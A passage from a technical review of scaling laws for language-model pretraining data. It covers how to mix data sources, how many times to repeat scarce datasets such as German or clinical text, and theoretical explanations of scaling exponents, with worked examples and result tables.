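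Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, ran an independent test on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. The average error was 2.2 per cent for the additive law, 3.0 for BiMix, 6.5 for RegMix and 7.0 for the exponential law. When the error was measured in nats instead, the exponential law almost matched the additive law and BiMix came last, so only the additive law's lead held on both measures. The additive law needs 595 constants for 17 sources, compared with 34 for BiMix.

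Fitting the law can also take more compute than the run it is meant to plan. The 160 fitting runs used about four times as much compute as training one 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens. Shukor and colleagues later found that about 10 mixtures were enough for three or four sources, and about 20 for six or eight.

They used the additive law to choose a mixture for that larger model. The weights with the lowest predicted average loss gave 12 per cent of the tokens to Common Crawl, 18 per cent to Stack Exchange and 17 per cent to Wikipedia, compared with 52, 3 and 4 per cent in the original collection. The model trained on the new mixture had a lower average loss than one trained on the original proportions or on equal shares. However, the law assumes unlimited data from each source. The new mixture requires about 27 billion Stack Exchange tokens (18 per cent of 150 billion), but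 SlimPajama contains only about 21 billion.

### A worked example with two sources

If the loss on each source depends only on its own weight, the best split has a simple formula. Suppose a lab wants to minimise

Σ a_i · h_i^(−γ)

where the weights h_i add up to 1 and a_i combines how hard source i is to predict with how much the lab cares about it. Giving source i a little more weight lowers the sum at a rate of γ · a_i · h_i^(−γ−1). At the best split this rate is the same for every source, because otherwise moving tokens from one source to another would help. Solving for the weights gives

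h_i ∝ a_i^(1/(1+γ))

Suppose the lab cares equally about prose and code, γ is 0.1, and training only on prose would give a loss of 2.4 nats on prose, while training only on code would give 0.6 nats on code. The ratio of the a's is 4:1, and 4^(1/1.1) is about 3.5, so prose gets 78 per cent of the tokens and code 22 per cent.

| Prose share | Code share | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average loss |
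|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.57 | 0.64 | 1.608 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.53 | 0.66 | 1.592 |
| 78% | 22% | 2.46 | 0.70 | 1.579 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.590 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.40 | 0.95 | 1.677 |

The average loss is nearly flat around the optimum. Any prose share between 60 and 90 per cent raises the loss by at most 0.013 nats, but giving one source almost no budget raises it by 0.1. The lab's priorities change the best split more than small errors in the fit do. If the lab cares twice as much about code, the ratio becomes 2:1 and the best split is about 65 to 35.

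### Why the best mixture differs from the target

In the example, the lab gives prose and code equal importance but should not train on equal amounts of them. Shukor and colleagues' fitted laws also predicted that, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and four sources, the best training mixture differs from the target mixture unless the target is a single source.

Dai and Zheng explain this with two effects. They assume that all sources share a set of common skills, such as grammar, and that each also has its own long tail of rarer skills. A model of limited size can't learn every tail, so the sources compete for its capacity. If x_i is the number of skills the model learns from source i, training chooses the x_i to minimise

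Σ h_i · c_i · x_i^(−b_i)

subject to a limit on their total that depends on the model size N. This is how the weight of one source can affect the loss on another even when the two have no rare skills in common.

Competition for capacity alone would make the target mixture the best one to train on. If the training weights equal the target weights, the model already divides its capacity in the way that minimises the target loss. The second effect is noise: a model learns a skill less accurately when it has seen few examples of it. The full formula is

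L_i = c_i · x_i^(−b_i) + A_i/(D·h_i)^(a_i) + E_i

The middle term, the noise term, has the same form as the worked example and favours sources that are hard to learn. With A_i in a ratio of 4:1, both exponents a_i at 0.1 and equal priorities, the noise term alone would give a 78:22 split and the capacity term alone would give 50:50. The best mixture lies between them. Training the same model on more tokens shrinks the noise term, which should move the best mixture towards the target. Enlarging the model without adding tokens should do the opposite.

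On the 64 models, this formula had an average error of 1.5 per cent with 85 constants, compared with 2.2 per cent for the additive law with 595. Sources do share some rare skills, contrary to the assumption, but in tests on synthetic data the error stayed low when they shared up to 40 per cent of those skills. The theory doesn't yet cover performance on sources outside the training mixture.

### Sources that help or hinder each other

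One source may also affect another more directly than through competition for capacity, by teaching the model something useful for the other. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such effects in 52 published models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They grouped the training data into eight types and scored each model on 11 benchmarks. On open-ended tasks the score was bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

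Their law lets each type of data change the exponent, so the mixture affects how fast loss falls with more data. Removing code from one full mixture lowered the fitted exponent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 0.45 to 0.18. Taking the data types into account raised the share of variation explained from 41 to 92 per cent on HumanEval and from 20 to 88 per cent on MBPP, another programming benchmark. Mathematical text had a larger positive coefficient than code on both benchmarks, while books and encyclopedias had negative ones.

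They then added a term for each pair of sources, which acts like extra tokens that appear only when both sources are present. Code with science and code with mathematics had the largest positive values, and mathematics with books had the clearest negative one. The evidence for these pair effects is much weaker than for single-source effects, and adding them raised the typical share of variation explained only from 90.6 to 91.2 per cent.

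Hamidieh and colleagues tested their estimates by using the single-source coefficients to predict the best and worst mixtures for each task, then training small models on those mixtures. They did not test the pair terms this way. The table shows bits per byte, where lower is better. The balanced mixture gives every source equal weight. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

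| Parameters | Task | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | HumanEval | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| 30 million | GSM8K | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| 30 million | IFEval | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| 150 million | HumanEval | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| 150 million | GSM8K | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| 150 million | IFEval | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six cases, but the balanced mixture ranked between them in only three. The coefficients are convincing for programming, where the gaps are large, but are only a rough guide elsewhere. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that the 52 models cover a narrow range of mixtures, so the coefficients show associations, not necessarily causes.

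Adding a data source can also harm models other than language models. Shen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care and found that adding patient records from a second hospital sometimes made a model less accurate for patients at the first.

### Does the best small-scale mixture stay the best?

Most of these methods choose a mixture with small models, then use it for a large one. RegMix assumes that mixtures keep their ranking as the scale grows. *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a counterexample. It trained a 774-million-parameter model on seven sources, using one mixture tuned for 300 million tokens and another for 1.2 billion. Each mixture did better at the scale it was tuned for. The differences in perplexity were below half a per cent, though, so each test run would need repeating to rule out chance.

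Their theory explains why the best shares should change with the budget. Suppose source i adds β_i · N_i^(−γ_i) to the loss, where N_i is now the number of tokens from that source. If γ_i is large, additional tokens from the source soon reduce the loss very little, so its share shrinks as the budget grows. Kang and colleagues prove that the best allocations at two budgets determine the best allocation at any larger one. If the best number of tokens from a source grows by some factor between the two budgets, at larger budgets it is multiplied by powers of that factor. The table shows an invented example with a clean source and a more diverse one.

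| Total budget | Clean source | Diverse source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens (pilot) | 60% | 40% |
| 4 billion tokens (pilot) | 50% | 50% |
| 17 billion tokens (predicted) | 40% | 60% |
| 72 billion tokens (predicted) | 31% | 69% |

Between the pilots, the best amount of clean text grows 3.3-fold and the best amount of diverse text grows fivefold. Applying the same factors again gives the third row. In the paper's own experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers dominated the best mixtures at small budgets, and the share of broad web text grew at larger ones.

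How much the extrapolation improves the model depends on how a lab averages its results. At 3 billion tokens, the AutoScale mixture had an average perplexity of 21.1 across the seven sources, against 21.7 for RegMix. Averaging the losses instead gives 2.95 nats for AutoScale and 2.93 for RegMix, which puts RegMix ahead. Average perplexity gives more weight to sources that are hard to predict, and AutoScale did best on books and C4 but worst on GitHub.

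Other studies also find that the best weights change with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with more general-knowledge data and less mathematics and code. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models with 122 million parameters and extrapolated to a billion. The mixture adjusted for the larger scale beat the one that was best at the small scale, and matched one from the additive law, which had been fitted to much larger runs.

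Rankings of mixtures still transfer from small models to large ones well enough to be useful. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, trained small and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of 24 topics and compared the resulting rankings. The correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million, the size RegMix uses. A high correlation over a wide range of mixtures doesn't guarantee the right order among the best few, though such mistakes do little harm because performance changes little near the optimum. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture tuned on a model with 8 billion parameters beat a manually tuned mixture on a model with 16 billion. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, attribute much larger transfer failures to scarce sources, which repeat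 more often as the budget grows.

When all sources are plentiful, a sensible plan is to tune the mixture on models with at least 15 million parameters, repeat the search at a second scale, and adjust the weights only if the best mixture clearly changes. Chen and colleagues recommend about three runs per source, plus three. When a lab keeps adding or revising sources, they suggest keeping the relative weights of the unchanged sources fixed and searching only for the rest. Over five rounds of changes that ended with 64 sources, this method needed 74 per cent fewer small runs than starting again each time and kept 95 per cent of the improvement over mixing sources in proportion to their size.

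## How often should a scarce dataset be repeated inside a larger mixture?

The mixture laws for plentiful sources stop applying once a source runs out. A lab may have only 100 million tokens of clinical notes or Swahili, and one pass over them would fill 1 per cent of a 10-billion-token training run. To give the source a larger share, the lab has to repeat it, while the rest of the mixture, usually web text, is not repeated.

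The number of passes over the scarce source is

r = h · D / U

where h is the source's mixture weight, D is the total number of tokens the run processes, and U is the number of distinct tokens in the scarce source. With 100 million distinct tokens and a weight of 10 per cent in a 10-billion-token run, the model processes 1 billion scarce tokens, so it sees each one 10 times.

The lab can reach 20 passes by raising the weight to 20 per cent, which cuts the web text from 9 billion tokens to 8 billion. It can also keep the weight at 10 per cent and train for 20 billion tokens, which doubles the web text to 18 billion. In an experiment, researchers can keep the weight and the run length and cut the scarce source to 50 million tokens. These three methods give the model different amounts of fresh text and distinct scarce text, so the loss differs even though r is 20 each time. Much of the disagreement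 about the best number of passes comes from studies that raised r in different ways.

### When repeats harm everything else

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90 per cent appeared once and 10 per cent came from a small pool repeated many times. They held the 10 per cent share fixed and varied the pool's size, for example 1 billion tokens seen 10 times or 10 million seen 1,000 times. Loss on ordinary held-out text was worst at intermediate levels of repetition. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times performed about as well as a model half its size.

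They suspect the cause is memorisation. A model can't memorise a large pool that it sees only a few times, so it keeps learning general patterns from it. It can memorise a tiny pool using little of its capacity. Between these extremes, it can still memorise the pool, but doing so uses a large part of its capacity.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with run lengths that grow with the model. They kept the 10 per cent share and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, mostly at or near the standard 20 tokens per parameter. The most harmful repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest, roughly in proportion to N^(−0.96), where N is the number of parameters. The pool of repeated data at the most harmful count grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.5 million.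 Training for longer or shorter barely moved the peak in harm. A similar peak appeared in a linear regression that could use only some of its input features, so the peak isn't specific to transformers.

At the worst repeat count, held-out loss was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent higher than without repetition. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even this small increase wastes a lot of compute. By their estimate, the 344-million-parameter model only matched a repetition-free run that used two thirds of the compute. They based the conversion from loss to compute on only six runs, so they treat the compute estimates as rough and the peak in loss as the reliable finding. They also warn against extending the trend to very large models, since the fitted line eventually puts the worst repeat count below one pass.

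In both studies, the repeated documents were an ordinary sample of the training text, and the loss was measured on general text. The results therefore show how much harm duplicates do when a lab fails to remove them, but a lab that repeats a scarce source on purpose mainly wants a lower loss on that source.

### How many passes a scarce source can take

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured this directly at Apple in more than 2,000 training runs of models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiments, German was the scarce source, limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and English web text filled the rest of each run. They tried 19 to 27 mixture weights for German at each combination of model size and German pool size, and trained for about 100 tokens per parameter. They repeated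 the design with French, Swahili and mathematical web pages.

When the German pool was small and had a high weight in the mixture, the loss on held-out German fell and then rose sharply. The best number of passes grew with run length and reached 15 to 20, while the rule for repeating a whole corpus is about four. Larger pools did best with fewer passes. Larger models overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss at every run length.

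Sedova and colleagues write that the start of overfitting depends only on r, regardless of how a run reaches that r. Their other results suggest that this holds only roughly, and only for a given model size, since the best r changed with run length and model.

Each extra pass over the scarce source lowers its training loss and widens the gap between training and held-out loss. Overfitting begins when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. If the model trains only on the scarce source, every update fits the same examples more closely. In a mixture, most updates come from text the model has never seen. These updates keep improving skills that also help on the scarce source, and they probably undo some of the changes that only help the model recall particular passages. Sedova and colleagues describe the generic text as a regulariser for this reason.

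English text was useful only because German was scarce. When Sedova and colleagues supplied about 60 billion distinct German tokens, raising the German weight always lowered the German loss. Repetition also hurts performance on the rest of the mixture. As the German pool grew from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the best German weight rose and the smallest model's average score on seven English benchmarks fell from 43.7 to 39.7 per cent.

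Wang and Kanamori (2026) show how much the share of fresh text matters in a control experiment from *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens three times, each time mixing 100 million tokens of formal mathematics and code with web text at a different weight.

| Weight of the scarce source | Passes | Loss on the scarce source | Loss on general text |
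|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 0.978 | 4.262 |
| 40% | 16 | 0.748 | 3.904 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.748 | 3.835 |

Halving the scarce source's weight from 80 to 40 per cent lowered both losses. Halving it again left the loss on the scarce source unchanged and slightly lowered the other. All three runs had the same length and learning-rate schedule, so differences in those can't explain the high loss at 32 passes. The experiment can't separate the benefit of fewer passes from the benefit of more web text, because the two changed together.

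### A law for the best weight

Sedova and colleagues turned their results into a formula that predicts the loss on the scarce source. It first converts the whole mixture into an equivalent number of generic tokens:

D_eff = (1 − h) · D + τ · U · [1 + r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

The first term counts the generic tokens, which never repeat. The second is the effective-data formula for repeated text, with r₁ in place of R*, multiplied by τ, the value of a fresh scarce token relative to a generic one. The loss for a model of fixed size is then

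L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ · h

where γ is a separate penalty on the scarce source's weight. A longer version adds terms for model size.

The best number of passes follows from asking what happens when the lab swaps one generic token for one scarce token. The swap removes 1 from D_eff and adds τ · e^(−(r − 1)/r₁), the value of one more repeated token. If γ is zero, the lab should keep swapping until the two are equal, which gives

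r = 1 + r₁ · ln τ

For example, if a German token is worth five English ones for predicting German and r₁ is 10, the best number of passes is about 17. With a pool of 100 million tokens, the German weight should be 17 per cent in a 10-billion-token run and 8.5 per cent in a run twice as long. Without the penalty, the best number of passes doesn't depend on the run length or the size of the pool. In the experiments it depended on both, so the γ term has to account for all the variation.

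Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each training run and tested it on the second half. They compared it with three laws adapted from earlier work. One treats repeated tokens as new, as mixture laws for plentiful sources do. Another weakens the exponent with each pass, as Goyal and colleagues did for images. The third applies a single discount to tokens from every source, following Muennighoff and colleagues. The first four columns show the share of variation in loss that each law explained. A negative number means the law predicted loss less accurately than always guessing the average would.

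| Law | German | Mathematics | Filtered web text | Wikipedia and scientific papers | Tokens wasted (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 26% |
| Repeats count as new | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 88% |
| Weakening exponent | 0.72 | 0.55 | −0.64 | 0.79 | 31% |
| One discount for all tokens | −40.7 | −0.49 | −2.19 | −1.16 | 47% |

The last column is the better guide for a lab. It gives the share of tokens the lab could have saved, while reaching the same loss, by using the best weight in hindsight instead of the one the law recommended. Treating repeats as new data gave reasonable loss predictions but very poor weights, because nothing in that law limits how much scarce text to add. Even the best law wasted about a quarter of the tokens in the typical case and at least 76 per cent in the worst tenth of cases.

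The law is much less reliable for a model larger than those in the fit. When Sedova and colleagues left out the largest model and predicted its best weight from the smaller ones, the waste was 24 per cent for mathematics and 58 per cent for German. For French and Swahili it was at least 94 per cent with every law, because the recommended weights fell outside the tested range. Wang and Kanamori point out that if the weight is fixed and the run gets longer, D_eff can only grow, so the predicted loss can only fall. Real runs of this kind overfit, so the law can help choose a weight for a run of known length but can't show when to stop a run at a given weight.

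### More than one scarce source

Labs often have several scarce sources at once. Sedova and colleagues mixed Wikipedia and scientific papers with web text in runs of 30 billion tokens, using a model with 101 million parameters. Weighting the two scarce sources in proportion to their sizes repeats both equally often, while equal weights repeat the smaller one more. Proportional weights gave a lower average loss when both sources were very scarce, but equal weights were better when the sources were larger.

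Choosing the number of passes separately for each source worked better than any proportional mixture. The law fitted to German and English gave the best number for a source of each size, 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, and a single run combined the two sources at those counts. The model still did worse on each source than when it trained on only that source and English, so the two scarce sources compete to some extent.

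The number of repetitions doesn't have to be exact. Sedova and colleagues marked every value of r whose loss was at least as good as the best result with 10 per cent less compute, and the range was wide, especially for small pools. A lab unsure whether 15 or 20 passes is better probably loses little by guessing.

### Repeat the best documents or widen the filter?

A lab that filters web text for quality controls how scarce its high-quality data are by choosing how strict the filter is. Sedova and colleagues ranked documents with a quality classifier, then used the best ones as the scarce source and unfiltered web text as the generic source. The top 1 per cent contained only 26 million tokens, and most mixture weights above 10 per cent led to overfitting on them. Lower-quality bands contained more text and could make up a larger share of the training run.

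For short runs, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss. At about 5 billion tokens, the wider band from the 90th to the 99th percentile overtook them, and by 30 billion tokens it had reached a loss of 2.33 nats, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent alone. With five times as much text in every band, the wider band overtook the narrower one at about 14 billion tokens. It had still not done so by 30 billion tokens when every band had ten times as much text.

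When they cut all the bands to the same size, about 135 million tokens, the strictest filter always gave the lowest loss. Wider bands therefore won because they contained more distinct text. Goyal and colleagues found the same trade-off with images. Here the model could also draw on unlimited unfiltered text, and widening the high-quality band was still better than repeating a narrow one. The law's predictions of the best weights for these quality bands were typically off by about a factor of three, so this choice needs to be measured directly.

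### A fixed pool and a growing model

Most labs find a good repeat count on a small model and then want to use it on a large one. Wang and Kanamori tested whether this works when the scarce source stays the same size. The source always had 100 million distinct tokens and made up 80 per cent of the training mixture, so a run with r passes processed 125 million × r tokens in total. They trained a separate model to the end for each repeat count, with a learning rate that fell over the whole run.

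The table shows which of the tested pass counts (4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 48) gave the lowest loss on held-out text from PubMed (biomedical papers) and Caselaw (court decisions).

| Parameters | 35 million | 50 million | 80 million | 200 million | 520 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 48 | 32 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Caselaw | 48 | 32 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The best repetition count for the smallest model may be above 48, the highest count tested. Training a 520-million-parameter model with the count that was best for the 80-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 nats on PubMed and 2.49 on Caselaw. These increases are far larger than the few hundredths of a nat that usually separate good training plans.

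On formal mathematics and code, the 520-million-parameter model reached a loss of 0.92 nats after 4 passes, 0.84 after 8 and 1.37 after 16. The gap between 8 and 16 passes was 0.52 nats in six pairs of runs and 0.51 in six new pairs with different random starts. The 8-pass runs also used half as many tokens as the 16-pass runs. The extra passes hurt performance only on the repeated source. For a 50-million-parameter model, going from 16 to 32 passes raised the loss on mathematics and code by 0.19 nats but lowered the loss on general text by 0.22.

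Wang and Kanamori describe these curves with one falling term and one rising term:

L = A_N + B · r^(−1/2) + P · N · r

A_N is a constant for each model size. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = (B/(2PN))^(2/3), so the best count falls by about 37 per cent each time the model doubles in size. They fitted the formula to the three smallest models and used it to predict the 200-million-parameter results before training at that size. It predicted best counts of 9.7 for PubMed and 11.4 for Caselaw, and the best whole numbers measured were 11 and 12. It was less accurate on mathematics and code, predicting 4 passes for the largest model when 8 was better.

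Because a single prediction can miss, they recommend carrying three candidates to the larger model:

1. Train small models of several sizes on the same set of counts.
2. At each size, work out how much worse each count is than the best one.
3. For each count, fit a straight line to this excess loss against the logarithm of model size, and extend it to the target size.
4. Treat negative predictions as zero, average over resampled random starts, and keep the three counts with the lowest predicted excess.

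For the 520-million-parameter model, the rule selected 4, 8 and 12 passes for PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 for Caselaw. Both sets contained the best of the seven counts, as did the sets for the 200-million-parameter model. Keeping the three best counts from the 80-million-parameter model instead would have raised the loss by 0.21 and 0.66 nats. Including the small runs, the method needs about two thirds less compute than testing all seven counts on the largest model. However, a fixed set of 8, 12 and 32 passes did equally well at 520 million parameters, so the tests don't yet show that the rule is better than a sensible guess.

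### A pool that grows with the model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, reached the opposite conclusion about model size. They trained every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, more than 100, so a model twice as large trained on twice as many tokens. The amount of distinct scarce data also grew with model size, because they set it at a fortieth, a twentieth or a tenth of the run's tokens. In each run, they repeated one scarce source (code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text) one to seven times and filled the rest with fresh web text.

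The best number of passes rose slightly with model size but varied more between sources. It was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Li and colleagues estimated each best number from a parabola fitted to the final losses. The estimates had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest loss on the source, 0.400 with model size, and 0.018 with the amount of distinct scarce data as a share of the run. So the best number was higher for sources that a model predicts well, and it hardly changed when the share of distinct data changed by a factor of four.

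One explanation is that each pass teaches the model more of the source's real patterns but also makes it fit more of the noise in the examples. In a simplified regression model, less noise provably delays the point at which further passes do harm. A source with a low loss is presumably less noisy.

The −0.944 correlation with loss is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes mainly from differences among four sources. Wang and Kanamori's results don't fit the pattern. Their 80-million-parameter model did best with 8 passes on mathematics and code, where its loss was 0.76, and with 24 passes on a pool derived from Wikipedia, where its loss was 2.91. Half of the Wikipedia pool contained deliberately added redundancy, which confounds the comparison, but a lab shouldn't choose a repeat count from the loss alone.

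Li and colleagues also compared repeated text with the same number of fresh tokens. On mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the data raised the loss only a little. On Wikipedia, the loss was clearly higher beyond two passes. Loss on scientific papers and news, which were not part of the repeated source, hardly changed when the researchers replaced fresh mathematics with repeats.

The learning-rate schedule also affected how many passes the model could take before its loss rose. A constant rate allowed the most passes, and the earlier the rate began to fall, the fewer it allowed. This may be because a low rate lets the model fit repeated examples more closely. Sedova and colleagues used a constant rate after a short warm-up, so their 15 to 20 passes may be too many for a run that ends with the usual decay.

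### Why the studies disagree about model size

For the first design in the table, the repetition count is the one that most harms general text, while for the others it is the one that works best for the scarce source.

| Study | Same for every model size | What happens to the data as r rises | Effect of a larger model on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | tokens per parameter, 10% repeated share | the repeated pool shrinks | falls |
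| Sedova and colleagues, at equal run lengths | scarce pool, total tokens | scarce share rises, web text shrinks | falls |
| Wang and Kanamori | scarce pool, 80% scarce share | the run gets longer, with more web text | falls |
| Li and colleagues, main design | tokens per parameter, scarce pool as a share of the run | scarce share rises, web text shrinks | rises slightly |

Li and colleagues also trained every model size on the same amount of data, and in that version the best repetition count fell as models grew. Because the same group got both results, the difference probably comes from how they scaled the data rather than from the text or training recipe. A larger model memorises a given pool faster, but if the run and the pool grow with the model, it also has more left to learn, which can offset the faster memorisation.

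The penalty law that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to repetition of a whole corpus supports part of this account. Balancing its data term against its penalty gives a best number of passes proportional to (U^(1−β)/N)^(1/(1+β)), where U is the corpus size and N is the model size. With the data exponent β at about 0.35, a model ten times larger should be trained for 5.5 times fewer passes over the same corpus, but only 1.8 times fewer if the corpus also grows tenfold. Growing the corpus along with the model removes most of the fall in passes but doesn't turn it into a rise. The law leaves out the fresh web text in a mixture, which may account for the rest.

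Sedova and colleagues found that, with 50 million German tokens, the best German weight was 9.5 per cent for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 per cent for a 539-million-parameter one. Over the full run of 100 tokens per parameter, these weights amount to about 19 and 20 passes through the data. The best number of passes was therefore nearly the same for a model five times larger, although both had the same amount of German data. The larger model was not tested beyond about 20 passes, so its best number could be higher.

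There is good evidence that the best number of repetitions falls as models grow if the pool and the run length stay the same. Only one study found that it rises when the model, pool and run length all grow together, and the rise was roughly one pass. A cautious reading is that the best number stays about the same if total tokens per parameter do.

### Matching the design to the decision

Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the harm to general text, which is relevant to a lab worried about duplicates left in its web data. Their results give a reason to remove documents that appear tens or hundreds of times before those that appear twice.

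If the model and run length are fixed and the lab only has to choose the weight of a scarce source, the design of Sedova and colleagues fits best. The lab can try several weights on a smaller model, fit the law and convert the result into passes. Starting at 15 to 20 passes makes sense only when the source is tiny compared with the run. If one pass over the source already fills 5 per cent of the run, 15 passes would take up three quarters of the training tokens, and the 3 to 6 passes that Li and colleagues found are a better guide.

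Wang and Kanamori's design suits a specialised model that trains mostly on one fixed collection. A lab training such a model should expect to reduce the number of passes as the model grows, and should test several pass counts at full size, since a wrong guess can raise the loss by more than a nat.

When the scarce data and the training run both grow with the model, the proxy method of Li and colleagues is the natural choice. A lab finds the best repetition count on a small model with the same number of tokens per parameter as the large one, then treats that count as safe for the large run. Li and colleagues found that a count that didn't cause overfitting in the small model didn't cause it in larger ones either.

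Many labs differ from all of these cases because their runs grow with the model while their supply of Swahili or clinical notes stays the same. None of the studies compared the best repetition counts across model sizes under this condition, and the only direct evidence is the pair of German weights above. Until someone tests it, these labs should choose a count using a proxy model with the same tokens per parameter and the same scarce pool, then try at least one lower count at full size.

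The largest model in any of the studies of scarce sources had 805 million parameters, far fewer than most models in use. The evidence on weight decay is also limited. Sedova and colleagues used 0.01 throughout, and Wang and Kanamori used 0.1. Stronger weight decay makes repeating a whole corpus much less harmful, so it might also allow more passes over a scarce source than these studies suggest.

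Many labs also fine-tune on the scarce source after pretraining, which adds passes over the same tokens. The three studies of scarce sources all measured loss at the end of pretraining, so they don't show how many passes a lab should leave for fine-tuning.

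## Why do the laws differ from one kind of data to another?

The best number of passes over a scarce source was higher for mathematics than for Wikipedia, and the exponents in the Baidu experiments were several times larger for photographs than for text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) instead stresses that exponents are often near 0.1 across many architectures, tasks and datasets, but it describes the reason for the laws as unclear.

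Most explanations start from the observation that a few patterns in data are very common and a great many are rare. A model learns the common patterns early, so the patterns it learns from each further increase in data come up less often and matter less.

### A learner that only memorises

Hutter built about the simplest model in which this happens. Each example is an item, such as a word, with a label. The learner stores every item it has seen, recalls the label when the item returns, and makes an error on anything new. Its error after n examples is therefore the chance that the next item is one it has never seen:

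error = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n

Here p_i is the frequency of item i, and (1 − p_i)^n is the chance that none of the n examples contained it.

Suppose item i has frequency 1/(i(i + 1)). The most common item then makes up half of all examples, the next a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the hundredth about one in 10,000. These frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of an item's rank. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above 1/n, which are roughly the first √n. The items beyond rank k have a combined frequency of 1/(k + 1). So after 100 examples the learner has seen about 10 items, and about one new example in 11 contains an item it hasn't seen. After 10,000 examples it has seen about 100 items, and the rate drops to about one in 101. A hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about ten, which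 is an exponent of 0.5.

If item frequencies fall as rank^−(1+s), error falls with an exponent of s/(1 + s). A smaller s leaves more of the total frequency in rare items, so the learning curve is shallower. The table compares Hutter's formulas for s = 1 (the example above) and s = 0.1 with the case of 1,000 equally common items.

| Examples | Error, s = 1 | Error, s = 0.1 | Error, 1,000 equally common items |
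|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 77% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 51% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 41% | practically 0 |

With s = 0.1 the exponent is 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on web text. When all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially instead of following a power law. Novikov also concludes that one learner can produce either curve, depending on the data.

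Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, since it never generalises from one item to a similar one. It also can't be used to derive a language model's exponent from word counts, because word frequencies in ordinary text have s close to 0, for which the formula gives an exponent of 0. When Hutter tried the model on 20,469 words from a book, the curve was only roughly a power law, and the error fell faster at large n because the text contains a finite number of distinct words.

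Data with a layered structure can produce an S-shaped learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data in which simple rules combine into larger ones. A network learns little from this data until it has enough examples to detect the lowest-level rules, and then its error drops.

### How finely the data cover the possibilities

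Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so counting items doesn't work for them. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) instead treats examples as points on a smooth surface with d dimensions. Here d is the number of independent ways the examples can vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of pixels. The network gives the right answer at each training point and interpolates between these points.

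In d-dimensional data, halving the typical distance from a new example to the nearest training point takes 2^d times as much data, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the dataset size. If the network interpolates between training points with nearly linear pieces, its error shrinks as the square of that distance, and its squared error shrinks as the fourth power, which gives a scaling exponent of 4/d. With 4 dimensions, doubling the data halves the squared error. With 40 dimensions, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

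Bahri and colleagues call this regime resolution-limited. It holds when the model is much larger than the dataset requires. In the variance-limited regime, a small model has far more examples than parameters, and the exponent is 1 for any kind of data. This follows from the same sampling-noise argument that Kaplan and colleagues used for their joint law.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds that in simple linear models, either data or model size limits performance at any given point. The limiting resource has an exponent that depends on the data, and the other has an exponent of 1. A pilot can therefore measure the wrong exponent if its model is too small. The loss then falls steeply towards a plateau set by the model's size, and the slope of that fall does not show how much a larger model would gain from more data.

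Bahri and colleagues confirmed the exponent of 1 for networks with about 1,000 parameters on several image datasets. They tested the resolution-limited formula by training networks to imitate another network whose inputs had between 2 and 9 dimensions, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. On real image datasets, the exponent's relationship to the estimated dimension was much less clear, so the formula can't yet replace measuring the exponent.

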